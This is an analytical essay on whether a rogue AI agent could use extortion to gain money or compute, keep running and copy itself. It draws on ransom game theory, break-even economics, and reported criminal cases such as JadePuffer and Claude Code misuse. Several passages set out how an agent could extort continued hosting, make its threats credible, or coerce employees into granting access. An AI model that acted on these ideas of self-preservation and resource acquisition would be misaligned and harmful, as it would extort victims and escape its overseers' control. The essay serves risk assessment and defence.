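# Extortion as a way for rogue AI agents to gain resources and persist

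## The question and the terms it needs

Extortion means getting money or some other benefit by threatening harm, as kidnappers do with hostages and criminal gangs do with companies' computer systems and data. A rogue AI agent is an AI system that acts over many steps with no person or organisation in effective control of it. Such an agent would run on processors that somebody owns, and with nobody paying on its behalf, it would have to get the money or the machines itself. The question is whether it could get enough through extortion to keep running and to copy itself.

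The expectation that an agent would seek resources comes from an argument that AI safety researchers call instrumental convergence. Money, computing power and continued operation help with almost any goal, so a system that pursues a goal persistently enough will tend to acquire them and resist interference. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) start from this argument in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* and ask how good the experimental evidence is. They define loss of control as a situation in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer what a system does. After grading 19 studies of eight relevant properties, they rated loss of control "weakly plausible". They rated autonomous replication, in which an AI system copies itself without human help, only "speculative" because the two available studies had conflicting results.

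Those grades measure the quality of the evidence, not probability, and they cover models only up to mid-2025. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), from Palisade Research, has since described tests in which an agent broke into a machine and set up a working copy of a model there, and the copy then did the same to another machine.

Extortion would have to compete with other sources of income. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that earn money to cover their own running costs, and lists freelance work, trading and publishing as options. One agent it describes earned about $200 in a week from more than 2,000 blog posts. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent which keeps adjusting its behaviour to raise revenue may find illegal work more profitable than legal work, even if nobody built it for crime. Training a model to respect law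 and ethics would make this less likely, though they do not count on it as a complete safeguard. It is also unclear whether agents would become more or less likely to turn to extortion as they grow more capable. A more capable agent is probably better at extortion, but it is also better at honest work, which attracts less police attention.

### Agents, weights and compute

An AI agent takes actions itself, whereas an ordinary chatbot produces text and leaves a person to act on it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as an AI that can make plans, adapt as it works through multi-step tasks, and interact with its environment "with little to no human oversight", for example by creating files, taking actions on the web or delegating to other agents. An agent consists of a model, usually a language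 model, and ordinary software that carries out each action the model proposes and returns the result to the model.

The model itself is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that capture what it learned in training. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes them as the parameters that define a model's behaviour. A developer can keep the weights private and sell access over the internet (a closed model) or publish them for anyone to download (an open-weight model). Casper and colleagues put open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. The distinction matters for rogue agents because an agent that runs on downloaded weights needs no developer's permission, and no developer can withdraw the model from it.

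A model's weights are easy to copy. One model in the Palisade tests has about 122 billion of them, which at two bytes each take up roughly 244 gigabytes and fit on an inexpensive external disk. Running the copy is harder. To produce even one word, a computer has to put the input through the model's layers of calculations, and doing this at a useful speed takes specialised processors with enough memory to hold the model. These processors, and time on them, are usually called compute. In the experiments of *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), each open-weight model ran on four Nvidia A800 data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) accordingly counts replication as complete only when an agent has deployed a working replica on other machines, with its weights, its application code and the software environment it runs in.

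An agent built on a closed model needs much less to copy itself. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* points out that only the agent software has to move, since each copy calls the same model over the internet. But the developer can shut the agent down by no longer serving the model, and somebody's account has to pay for every call.

### From leverage to copies

To live on extortion, a rogue agent would have to complete a chain of six steps:

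1. It gains leverage over a victim, by holding something the victim needs back or would pay to keep private.
2. The victim pays.
3. The agent keeps the money, which means that no exchange, bank or police force freezes or seizes it first.
4. It turns the money into compute.
5. It runs on that compute and starts copies of itself.
6. The agent or its copies repeat the process before the money runs out.

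The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, drew up a more general list for *RepliBench*, its set of tests for autonomous replication. The four requirements are obtaining the model's weights, deploying onto new machines, obtaining money or compute, and keeping access to the machines while evading human control. Extortion is one way to meet the requirement for money. AISI tested the component tasks separately and warned that passing all of them would not guarantee that a model could replicate from end to end. The same caution applies to extortion, because breaking into a company is only part of one step.

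Qu and colleagues put the economics into two conditions. The first is that expected revenue covers operating cost over some period:

E[R] ≥ C

Here R is revenue and C is the total cost of running the model, outside tools, cloud servers, transaction fees, and failed attempts that the agent has to retry. The second condition, for survival, is that new copies must start up faster than existing ones are shut down. Without it, even a rich agent is fragile, because switching off its only machine stops it.

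Extortion does not fit the revenue condition well, because ransoms come irregularly while compute has to be paid for continuously. Suppose that one attempt in ten ends in a payment and that attempts are independent. The chance of ten failures in a row is then about 35 percent (0.9 to the tenth power). An agent whose reserves cover only ten attempts would therefore run out of money about a third of the time before collecting any ransom, however large that ransom would have been. So besides earning more than it spends on average, the agent needs savings, a sponsor to cover its early costs, or machines that it does not pay for.

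### Ransomware, stolen data and insurance

Most of the evidence on how victims behave comes from two kinds of computer extortion. In ransomware, the attacker encrypts a victim's data and demands payment for the key needed to read it. In data-theft extortion, the attacker copies the data and demands payment for not publishing it. Many attacks combine the two. A victim with good backups can often restore encrypted files without paying, but backups don't prevent publication. A victim who pays for a key can also find out whether it works, while one who pays to prevent publication has to rely on the attacker's promise indefinitely.

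Kidnap-and-ransom insurance reimburses a ransom paid for a kidnapped person and supplies professional negotiators. Companies buy it for staff who work in dangerous places. Cyber insurance covers a company's losses from attacks on its computer systems. It typically pays for investigators, lawyers, data restoration and lost business, and many policies also reimburse a ransom. With both kinds of insurance, someone other than the victim bears part of the cost and usually has a say in the negotiations.

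### Who is behind the demand

News reports use "AI extortion" for situations that have little in common. In the most familiar one, a criminal uses AI as a tool. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) cites cases documented by the AI company Anthropic in which language models interpreted stolen data, helped profile victims and wrote extortion messages, while people kept control of the overall aims.

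A criminal can also let an agent run the operation. In the 2026 JadePuffer ransomware case, an agent carried out the technical steps, but a person had set up the operation and chosen the victim, as Сизов (2026) reported in *Перша автономна атака ШІ програми-вимагача потребувала контролю людини*.

A rogue agent is one that currently has no human principal, meaning nobody on whose behalf it acts and who can direct it. How it originated doesn't matter. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, draw a similar distinction based on cause, between misuse, in which people deliberately use AI for harm, and misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that conflict with human intentions. They add that many real risks mix the two. Rogue agents are a good example, because a person may well have started one on purpose. Qu and colleagues describe agents that keep earning after the developer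 who launched them has abandoned them.

A practical test is to ask who can stop the agent and who holds the money. Qu and colleagues sketch several arrangements between a developer and an agent's copies. If all copies draw on a wallet that the developer shares, the developer can cut them off by withdrawing the funds. If each copy controls its own wallet, the developer has neither income nor leverage. In an intermediate arrangement, copies keep private wallets but pass part of their surplus to the developer, who then profits from the agents but may be unable to stop them. This arrangement worries copycat criminals least and investigators most, because investigators can trace the surplus to a person, but seizing it leaves the agents running.

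An agent that disobeys is not necessarily rogue. In August 2026, Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* described an Australian man who asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The assistant cancelled a stranger's booking to do it. Nobody had authorised the cancellation, but the assistant was still carrying out its owner's request. Axios found the same pattern across dozens of AI breaches, with agents improvising ways to pursue objectives that people had set.

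Criminals' use of AI is therefore evidence about only some of the steps a rogue agent would need to complete. It can show that a model can write a persuasive threat, or that an agent can complete an attack without a person operating it. If a person provided the servers and stood to collect the ransom, it is weak evidence of whether an agent could use the proceeds to keep itself running.

### Money or concessions

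A rogue agent could use extortion to get things other than money. It could threaten the company whose servers it occupies so that the company leaves it running, or threaten an employee to get access to a system. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of how an AI system could persist despite attempts to shut it down. It could copy itself to new hardware, or it could use offensive capabilities to deter people from regaining control. Extortion to stay running would be a case of the second.

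An agent that extorts concessions rather than money avoids the hardest financial steps, which are hiding a ransom and converting it into compute. A law against ransom payments, such as the ban the British government proposed for public bodies in 2025, might not cover concessions, and an insurer would have no ransom to reimburse.

The drawbacks of demanding concessions instead of money look just as large, though. Almost any company has money, but very few people can grant an agent the particular access or running time it needs. A victim can also withdraw permission to keep running once the threat loses its force, whereas a cryptocurrency payment is hard to reverse. And a victim who is told to keep an agent running learns which machines to watch. A concession might be enough for an agent that has to survive a shutdown next week, but one that spreads to many machines needs either money or a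 steady supply of stolen compute.

### What human extortion can and cannot show

The known AI cases have people behind them, so the best evidence on the later steps comes from human extortionists. That evidence is plentiful, and the same kind of person decides whether to pay in either case. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) gives some support for applying it to AI. Experts considered how much AI would raise the ransoms that criminals get from companies with revenue of $10 million to $50 million. They strongly agreed that the victim's finances, backups and insurance limit the payment, and that the attacker's skill matters little beyond basic competence. Some expected AI to help by identifying the most damaging data and judging what a victim could afford. Others replied that criminals already use professional pricing strategies.

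These judgments are about criminals with AI assistance, and the experts were sceptical partly because they were reasoning from AI skill at cryptography, which has little to do with negotiation. Still, the central point seems right to the extent that a company's bank balance does not depend on who is threatening it.

The analogy could fail on the extortionist's side, first because of the cost per attack. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) describes a research prototype in which a language model ran an attack from start to finish for about $0.70 in model usage. Gangs with staff to pay had favoured large targets, with average payouts above $2 million by 2025. At under a dollar a run, extorting small victims becomes worthwhile. But the $0.70 covers a single run and leaves out failed attempts, bargaining and whatever the agent loses in turning a ransom into compute.

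Fear of arrest restrains people and gives police something to threaten them with. Nobody can imprison an AI agent, and Qu and colleagues note that legal systems do not recognise AI software as an independent legal actor. Liability falls on developers, deployers or operators, whom investigators may be unable to find. The nearest substitutes for arrest are shutting the agent down and seizing its funds. Arrest still matters if the agent needs human accomplices, who can go to prison.

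Victims may trust a rogue agent less than a criminal gang. A gang that has unlocked files after earlier payments gives the next victim a reason to believe it will do so again, while a new agent has no such record. Victims may also doubt that a promise made by one copy of the agent binds the others.

Human criminals need money they can spend on ordinary life without attracting attention. An agent needs compute, and Qu and colleagues report that some sellers of model access and cloud services accept cryptocurrency, so an agent could spend a cryptocurrency ransom without first converting it to cash. But an agent with no income loses its machines when the rent is due, so it can't lie low for a year as a gang can.

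Whether a rogue AI agent could use extortion to gain resources and persist depends on why victims pay, what AI agents have already done, how much extortion earns, and how much compute the earnings would buy. The plan could fail if the agent can't use the money to rent machines, or if victims' own incentives, insurers' practices or laws against payment keep victims from paying.

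## When a victim pays, and what the extortionist must be able to deliver

A victim who cares only about money pays a ransom when paying costs less than refusing. This depends on more than the size of the threatened damage, because payment rarely undoes all of it and the extortionist may not keep its word.

### The highest ransom worth paying

Let L be the loss if the victim refuses, and A the loss that remains even if the victim pays and the extortionist delivers. Let q be the delivery probability, which is the chance, as the victim sees it, that the extortionist does what it promised after payment. A victim who refuses loses L. A victim who pays a ransom R loses R + A if the extortionist delivers and R + L if it doesn't, so the expected loss from paying is R + qA + (1 − q)L. Paying makes sense as long as this is no greater than L. Rearranging gives the highest ransom worth paying, at which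 the victim is as well off paying as refusing:

R = q(L − A)

Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker has encrypted a company's files. Refusing to pay would cost the company $2 million. Paying and recovering the files would still leave $1.2 million of losses, because the company has already lost a week's business and needs investigators, lawyers and new equipment either way, so payment can save at most $800,000. If the company thinks the attacker is 80 percent likely to deliver, it should pay up to $640,000. At 20 percent the limit drops to $160,000, and at zero it should pay nothing, however severe the damage.

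Real victims don't follow this formula exactly. A company that would go bankrupt without its files may pay more than the formula allows, and one that can't raise the cash will pay less. Some victims refuse to pay on principle, or because sanctions law may forbid sending money to the attacker. But to get more money, an extortionist still has to increase either the harm that payment would prevent or the victim's confidence that payment will prevent it.

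### What the attacker needs to break even

An attacker loses money if the share of its victims who pay falls below its break-even payment rate. This rate is the cost of each successful break-in, including the failed attempts behind it, divided by what the attacker keeps from each ransom after seizures and the fees for moving the money.

To use invented figures again, a gang that spends $24,000 per successful break-in and keeps $150,000 per ransom breaks even if 16 percent of its victims pay. An agent that does the same work for $3,000 breaks even at 2 percent. Lowering this break-even rate is probably the main way cheap AI agents change the economics of extortion, although they don't make any victim more willing to pay.

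An attacker with low costs can also profit when victims doubt that it will deliver, though it earns nothing if nobody believes it at all. The company above would pay a $150,000 ransom even if it thought there was only a 20 percent chance that the attacker would deliver. If one victim in twenty has as much at stake as that company, a gang trusted this little would lose money, while an agent trusted no more than the gang would still make a profit because its costs are lower.

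### Why a threat needs some irrationality

The formula gives a ceiling, and a victim who haggles may settle well below it. The game theorist Reinhard Selten modelled the haggling in a kidnapping game published in 1977, which Iqbal, Masson and Abbott (2017), in *Kidnapping model*, restate and extend. The moves are as follows:

1. The kidnapper decides whether to take a hostage and, if so, demands a ransom D.
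2. The family offers C, which can be anything from zero to D.
3. If the offer falls short, the kidnapper may kill the hostage in a fit of anger. The probability is a(1 − C/D), where a is a constant between 0 and 1, so full payment carries no risk and an offer of nothing carries a risk of a.
4. If that doesn't happen, the kidnapper makes a calculated choice between releasing the hostage for C and killing the hostage.
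5. The police catch the kidnapper with probability k, and the family then recovers any ransom it paid.

The way to solve such a game is to start from the end. A calculating kidnapper always releases the hostage at step 4, because killing brings in no money and a harsher punishment. The family knows this, so the chance of an angry killing at step 3 is its only reason to offer anything. It meets a small demand in full, because the saving from haggling isn't worth the risk. It offers only part of a larger demand, and nothing at all once the demand is high enough. The kidnapper does best with the largest demand that the family will meet in full:

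D = [a/(1 + a)] × [W/(1 − k)]

Here W is the family's loss, in money terms, if the hostage dies. The solution is a subgame perfect equilibrium, which means that neither side would gain by departing from its plan at any point in the game, including points that the players never reach. This rules out threats that a player would not carry out.

The whole result depends on the assumption about anger. If a is zero, the best demand is also zero, because the family can offer a token sum knowing the kidnapper will take it. If W is the $800,000 that payment could save in the earlier example and we ignore the police, the ransom is $200,000 when a is one third. Even when a is close to 1, the ransom is only about $400,000, half the ceiling. *To pay or not* (Cartwright, Hernandez-Castro and Cartwright, 2019) suggests that a criminal who refuses all counter-offers could get close to the full amount.

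In Selten's game, the kidnapping is worthwhile only if aW/(1 + a) exceeds kX, where X is the kidnapper's loss from being caught. X is probably smaller for an agent, which can't go to prison. For a, the victim's belief matters, and people may more readily believe that software will do something senseless than that a businesslike gang will.

### The same game with files as the hostage

Cartwright and colleagues adapt Selten's game to ransomware. The order of moves and the equilibrium demand stay the same, but the hostage is now a set of files, and the criminal bears a cost for helping a paying victim decrypt them. The criminal attacks only if the files are valuable enough for the expected ransom to cover that cost and the risk of punishment.

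Their variations on the game deal more directly with delivery. In one, decryption sometimes fails, so a victim who pays still loses the files with probability β. The equilibrium ransom then falls to (1 − β) times its former size, the same effect that q has in the formula for the highest ransom worth paying.

In another variation, the criminal can take the money without going to the trouble of returning the files. Cheating is then worthwhile even if returning them takes little effort, unless the police have a fair chance of catching the criminal and punish destroying files more harshly than returning them. The victim foresees this and refuses to pay, so the criminal has no reason to attack. Cartwright and colleagues conclude that the option to cheat can only hurt a criminal.

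An extortionist profits most from a reputation for being ruthless with victims who refuse and reliable with those who pay. That reputation is hard to build, because a victim who complains online that the attacker destroyed the files may not say whether the cause was a low offer, a technical fault or fraud. A rogue agent would find it even harder, because erratic behaviour makes its threats more believable but its promises less believable.

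The basic game also assumes that the criminal knows how much the victim values the files. When Cartwright and colleagues drop this assumption and let some victims value their files highly and others less, the criminal's best choice is sometimes a ransom that only the first group will pay. The others refuse and lose their files, so some refusals are normal even when everyone calculates correctly.

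### Backups and cheap attacks

The victim can also act before the attack. *On the Economics of Ransomware* (Laszka, Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) models organisations that choose how much effort to put into backups and an attacker that chooses how hard to attack and what ransom to demand. In the model, a victim pays if the ransom is no more than the value of the data that its backups failed to save. Like A in the formula above, the cost of business interruption doesn't affect this decision, because the victim bears it either way.

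In equilibrium, the attacker sets the ransom at exactly that remaining loss. If that loss differs between organisations, the attacker charges either the lower amount, which everyone will pay, or the higher one, which only the worst-prepared or most data-dependent will pay. If the expected ransoms don't cover its costs, it doesn't attack.

How well backups deter attacks then depends on what attacks cost. In a numerical example with 100 organisations, the attacker gives up on its own once the unit cost of attacking rises above 15. Between 10 and 15, the organisations could deter it by backing up more than each would choose to alone. Below 10, deterrence is unrealistic, although better backups still reduce victims' losses. The units are arbitrary, but an AI agent that makes attacks cheaper brings organisations closer to the point where backups limit the damage without stopping the attacks.

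The main assumption is that payment always restores the data (q = 1). Laszka and colleagues also limit the deterrent effect to ransomware, not data theft.

### When a criminal keeps its word

A real extortionist can cheat a victim who pays, which Selten's kidnapper and Laszka's attacker can't do. It has a reason to keep its word only if later victims will find out whether it did. *Ransomware and Reputation* (Cartwright and Cartwright, 2019) studies this with a repeated game. In each period the criminal attacks a new victim and names a ransom, the victim decides whether to pay, and the criminal decides whether to bear the cost of returning the files. Victims may know what happened to earlier victims.

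If victims can't tell one extortionist from another, returning files costs money and earns no trust, so the criminal never does it. Victims eventually learn this and stop paying. At the other extreme, if a single failure to deliver ends all future payments, the criminal always returns the files, provided it cares enough about future income. If returning files costs 1 percent of the highest value that any victim puts on them, even a criminal who values next period's income at less than 5 percent of today's can meet the paper's condition. If the cost is 10 percent, the criminal must value next period's income at at least about a third of today's.

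Cartwright and Cartwright also simulated victims who judge the criminal by how it treated the last few who paid. Always returning the files earned the most over a long run of victims. Never returning them earned more at first, because word took time to spread. It remained the better strategy in most cases for a criminal with a short horizon and high costs of returning files. In *Ransomware Negotiation*, Zhang et al. (2025) model credibility more directly, counting any gain or loss of it as part of the attacker's payoff.

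Where reputation works, it can support a payment equilibrium, a stable state in which enough victims pay to keep extortion profitable and enough extortionists deliver to make paying sensible. Ransomware that encrypts files seems to have come close to this. *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025) covers 481 attacks on organisations between 2019 and the start of 2023, using records from the Dutch police and an incident response company. Of the 119 victims who paid, three never received a key, and eight received one that came late or only partly worked. At least nine faced a further demand after paying.

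In one of these cases, a manufacturer paid about €22,000 but received only one of the three keys it needed. It got the other two without paying more, by pointing out that failing to deliver them would damage the attacker's reputation. Cartwright and Cartwright's model predicts that such an argument should work.

The failure counts are minimums, since victims don't always report what happened afterwards. Results were much worse in a 2018 industry survey that Cartwright and Cartwright cite, where only about half of the victims who paid recovered their data. The Dutch sample leans towards larger victims and towards well-known gangs with a reputation to protect, which may explain much of the difference.

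### Why stolen data is harder to sell back

A victim can sometimes test a key before paying. In one negotiation that Meurs and colleagues reproduce, the Akira gang offered to decrypt two or three files as proof. Once a victim has recovered everything, the attacker has no more files to withhold. But a victim can't verify that an attacker has deleted stolen data, because copying leaves no trace on the original and nobody can prove that no other copy exists.

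Victims can't easily check that stolen data has been deleted, which makes it harder to trust both the individual deal and the criminal's reputation. A victim who pays for a decryption key soon finds out if it doesn't arrive, but a criminal who keeps data after promising to delete it may appear honest for years. A long record of apparent good behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the criminal deletes the data. Keeping it can also be profitable. *Deception in Double Extortion Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2023) cites a model by Li and Liao in which selling the data earns more than the reputation gained by deleting it.

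Paying also prevents less of the harm. Coveware, which handles extortion cases for victims, argues in *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) that paying doesn't remove the legal duty to notify people whose data was taken and does little to avoid lawsuits. In the formula, this means A is close to L. Suppose the company in the earlier example faces a data-theft demand with the same L of $2 million, but A is $1.8 million and q is 0.2. The highest ransom worth paying is then $40,000. To break even at that ransom, the gang that spends $24,000 per break-in would need 60 percent of such victims to pay, and the agent that spends $3,000 would need 7.5 percent.

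A victim may doubt the threat itself. An attacker who has encrypted files has already done the damage, but one who threatens to publish data still has to do so, and may not have the data. In about half of the attacks in the 2023 study, nobody could establish, even in hindsight, whether the attacker had taken any data. Evidence of theft can make a victim more or less willing to pay. One victim that saw a list of stolen files paid to protect its customers' data, despite having backups. Another saw such a list, decided that the files didn't matter and refused to pay.

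In several recent cases, extortionists have broken promises to delete data. When police took down the LockBit ransomware gang in February 2024, they found data that it had promised paying victims it would delete. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* notes that many lawyers and incident responders had recommended paying LockBit because it had a strong financial incentive to keep its promises. LockBit did have a financial incentive, but only to appear to delete the data, since no victim could check whether it had.

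In June 2026 a new group called Icarus broke into the software supplier Klue and took millions of sales and customer records belonging to Klue's clients. Somebody reportedly paid for the data's deletion. It then emerged that a separate criminal group had kept the victims' names and samples of the data, so the victims could be extorted again. The group that took the money may have been unable to have all the data deleted, because it no longer controlled every copy.

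The Silent Ransom Group extorts law firms and other companies without encrypting anything. Its internal chat logs leaked, revealing the identities of several victims who had paid to keep their incidents secret, according to Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026). An extortionist that intends to keep a secret still has to protect its records from hackers, police and disgruntled members.

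All of these accounts come from Coveware, whose parent company, Veeam, sells backup software, which gives it some interest in discouraging payment. The cases were also chosen because they were failures, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate. In the Dutch data, none of the nine or so repeat demands came from an attacker exploiting data it had failed to delete. The true probability that an attacker will delete the data as promised is unknown. But the ransom depends on what victims believe, and victims have grown more sceptical, with payment in theft-only cases near record lows in 2026. Extortionists can still profit when q is low. The Silent Ransom Group collected some very large payments from law firms that year, presumably because confidentiality is worth so much to a law firm that even a small chance of preserving it justifies a large ransom.

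### Would victims believe a rogue agent?

A new agent has no record, and it can easily replace a bad name with a new one. Victims who understand this have little reason to trust a name they haven't seen before. This matches the case in Cartwright and Cartwright's model where victims can't tell extortionists apart and an extortionist's best policy is to cheat.

Honest mistakes would hurt it too, because they lower q just as fraud does. The agent in the JadePuffer case, for example, lost the key that its victim would have needed. An agent may also no longer be running when it has to deliver. Human gangs occasionally become unavailable too. In January 2020, attackers using a normally reliable type of ransomware disappeared for several weeks while negotiating with Coveware, then returned and said that illness had left them unable to deliver anything. An agent that depends on rented machines could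 vanish more easily and leave no colleague to hand over the key.

Few ransomware gangs face arrest, and those that keep their promises to victims who pay do so mainly to protect future income. An agent's immunity from prison therefore matters less than whether it could build a reputation worth protecting.

Cryptography offers a partial answer. A signing key is a secret number that its holder uses to mark messages, so that anyone can check that they came from the same holder. An agent that kept one key could link all its dealings to a single identity, and imitators couldn't use its reputation. *Game Theoretic Modelling of a Ransom and Extortion Attack on Ethereum Validators* (2023) describes a narrow case in which an attacker uses cryptography to make a threat credible, by proving that it holds the key controlling a victim's deposit on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. But this proves only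 that the attacker can do harm, not that it will stop after payment. A signing key has the same limitation, so it helps only if earlier victims are willing to confirm that they paid and got what they paid for, and most would rather keep quiet. The firms that negotiate for victims do remember how particular gangs behave, though, and they might come to serve as an agent's references.

Copies of an agent that shared an identity could build a record faster than a single agent, if they all delivered. But one careless or dishonest copy would damage the record for all of them. A copy that cares mainly about its own survival would be tempted to cheat, because it would keep the whole gain and bear only part of the harm. Copies that pursue a common goal would be less tempted, but victims could not easily tell which kind they were dealing with.

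An agent doesn't age or retire, so it might put a high value on future ransoms. But an agent that expects to be shut down soon, or that can't pay next month's rent, has a short horizon, which makes cheating profitable. Much of what a gang spends on returning files goes to guiding victims through decryption, which a language model can do cheaply. In Cartwright and Cartwright's model, making it cheaper to return files makes doing so worthwhile even for quite impatient criminals.

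The victim may also never learn that it is dealing with a rogue agent. If the demand looks like any other ransomware demand, the victim will probably apply the same q it would give an unknown gang. The agent would then benefit from human criminals' reputation for reliability, at least until enough agents had failed to deliver.

A rogue agent could plausibly persuade victims that it will supply a working decryption key, especially after some successful deals. It is much less likely to persuade them that it has deleted their data. Victims cannot verify deletion, even if the agent has a signing key and values future deals. If the agent copies itself, they have even more reason to suspect that it has copied their data too.

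### Demands for control instead of money

In the games above, the victim can hand over only money. An agent might instead demand access to a system, or to be left running. Let K be the victim's expected loss from complying. As with a ransom, the victim should comply if K is no greater than q(L − A), but K behaves differently from a sum of money.

A victim can lose much less by complying than the agent gains. A company with idle processors loses little by letting an agent keep running on them, and the agent doesn't have to convert a ransom into compute. An agent could therefore get computing time from some victims who would never pay a ransom large enough to buy the same amount.

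An agent can use the control it gains to do further harm. Suppose that hosting the agent costs the company in the earlier example $20,000 a month, and that q is 0.8. The $640,000 limit would cover 32 months. But if the company sees a 10 percent chance that the agent will use its access to cause $10 million of damage, this adds $1 million to K, which alone exceeds the limit, so the company should refuse from the start.

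A concession can also put the extortionist in a stronger position to make the next demand. The closest evidence is the repeat demands in the Dutch data, although these were all for money. The victims almost always lacked usable backups, so after the first payment the attacker still held something they needed. One company paid €10,000 and then faced a demand for about €1.3 million more. It refused, and spent between €2.5 million and €3.5 million on recovery. An agent with lasting access to a victim's systems would be in a similar or stronger position than those attackers. A victim who expects further demands will set q low, since delivery now includes not making them.

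An agent that holds stolen data could refrain from publishing it for as long as the company lets the agent run. Under this ongoing arrangement, each side can punish the other for breaking the deal, so neither has to trust a one-off promise. This suits stolen data better than a single payment does, because the victim needs continued silence in either case. But the company can use the time to notify its customers, replace the affected systems and call in the police, so the agent probably gains only weeks or months of running time.

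The calculation changes again when the agent threatens one employee instead of the company. An employee who refuses is harmed personally, for example by the exposure of a private secret, but if the employee complies, most of the harm falls on the employer. To avoid personal embarrassment, an employee might therefore grant access that puts millions of dollars at risk. An employee who complies mainly risks dismissal or prosecution if the employer finds out. Harsher penalties give employees more reason to refuse, but they also discourage those who have already given in from admitting it. Employers may do better to make it safe to report threats and to help employees deal with the consequences, so that employees have less to lose by refusing.

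## What AI agents have done so far

As of early December 2026, no AI agent without a human principal is publicly known to have collected a ransom. Such a case could go unnoticed, because victims often keep payments quiet and a rogue agent's demand might look like a criminal gang's. Agents have, however, carried out several of the steps involved separately. In the extortion cases that involved agents, a person set the aim and stood to receive the money.

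### Extortion run by agents for criminals

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, a programming agent built on Anthropic's model Claude, against at least 17 organisations in about a month. The victims included government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services. The criminal stole data without encrypting anything, and threatened to publish it unless the victim paid, usually between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin.

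Claude did much of the work that a gang's staff would otherwise do. It broke into networks, helped decide which data to take, and read victims' financial records to work out how much to demand. It also drew up "profit plans" that compared extorting the organisation with selling the data or extorting individuals named in it. Anthropic published a reconstructed ransom note with a six-figure demand, described as non-negotiable and much smaller than the losses from refusing, and a promise to delete the data.

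The criminal stayed in control of the operation and gave Claude standing instructions, which falsely described the work as authorised security testing. Anthropic was also able to stop it by banning the accounts. The company didn't say whether any victim paid. The case is good evidence that an agent can gain leverage over victims and set a price, but not that it can collect the money.

A year later, agents were doing a larger share of the work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including several by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to leak it. One affiliate broke into a software provider and stole data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. The affiliate also collected login tokens for more than 40 companies in about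 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Across the operations in the report, people still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen.

In one of these operations, the attackers stole a victim's key for an AI service and used it at the victim's expense for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A rogue agent could cover some of its running costs in the same way, but only until the owner noticed the bill or the provider cancelled the key. Anthropic picked these cases because they were unusual, so we can't infer from them how common such operations are.

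### JadePuffer

In July 2026 the cloud security company Sysdig reported what it considered the first documented ransomware operation that a language model carried out from start to finish. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes an agent that searched one compromised machine for passwords and keys and then attacked a separate database server. On that server it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals along with whole databases, and left a ransom note with a Bitcoin address and an email contact.

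The agent issued more than 600 distinct sets of commands. When a login failed, it found the likely cause and issued a working fix 31 seconds later, faster than a person could plausibly have read the error and written the new code. Its code also contained comments explaining its choices, such as which databases were most worth deleting. People rarely annotate commands they will use once, but language models do so by default.

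Clark later clarified that a human had set up the infrastructure, found the initial credentials and chosen the victim before the agent started, according to ITPro's *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'*. Sysdig never established where the credentials for the database server came from.

The attack probably couldn't have earned its operator anything. The agent generated a random encryption key, displayed it once, and neither stored it nor sent it anywhere, so it couldn't have restored the records after payment. That alone would not have made a first victim less likely to expect the records back, because the victim had no way of knowing that the key was gone.

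The payment address is the more basic problem. It appears throughout Bitcoin's developer documentation as a standard example, so it would have appeared many times in a language model's training data. It also belongs to a live wallet, which has received about 46 bitcoin over 737 transactions, and somebody has moved every deposit out immediately. Clark's two possible explanations are that the model reproduced the address from its training data and the wallet belongs to a stranger who takes whatever arrives, or that the operator controls the wallet. Sysdig can't tell which is true, but the first seems more likely, because the second requires the operator to own one of the best-known example addresses. If the first is right, a victim who paid would have been sending money to someone with no part in the attack.

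The agent may not have had any stolen data to threaten its victim with, either. According to a comment in its code, it had backed up the databases to another server before deleting them, but Sysdig found no evidence of this.

The operator soon fixed the problem with the key. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) reports that the same operator, identified by the same contact address, returned later in July with purpose-built ransomware. This version locks the encryption key so that only the holder of a matching private key can recover it, so the holder can unlock a victim's files after payment. The new note gives no Bitcoin address and tells victims to email for payment instructions, so a person or an agent has to reply.

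The new version also encrypts more valuable files. It targets about 180 file types, including trained AI models, which Clark estimates would cost $75,000 to $500,000 each to rebuild. A victim without backups could lose much more than in the earlier attack. The agent took about five and a half minutes to write and repeatedly correct the scripts it needed to get the ransomware onto the host machine. Clark reports no payment in either attack.

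ZeroFox, a security company that analysed the first attack, thought that autonomous agents were still unreliable and likely to produce extortion demands that didn't work. That was a fair description in early July, but the operator corrected the worst faults in less than three weeks. A rogue agent would have to notice and correct such faults itself. It would also have to store the private key where it would survive the loss of any one machine, or it could again be unable to decrypt the data it promises to restore.

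### How autonomous was it?

Some early coverage claimed more than the evidence supported. *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says* (Constantin, 2026) described an attack that no human directed. The OECD's *JADEPUFFER* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its AI incidents database, has "fully autonomous" in its title.

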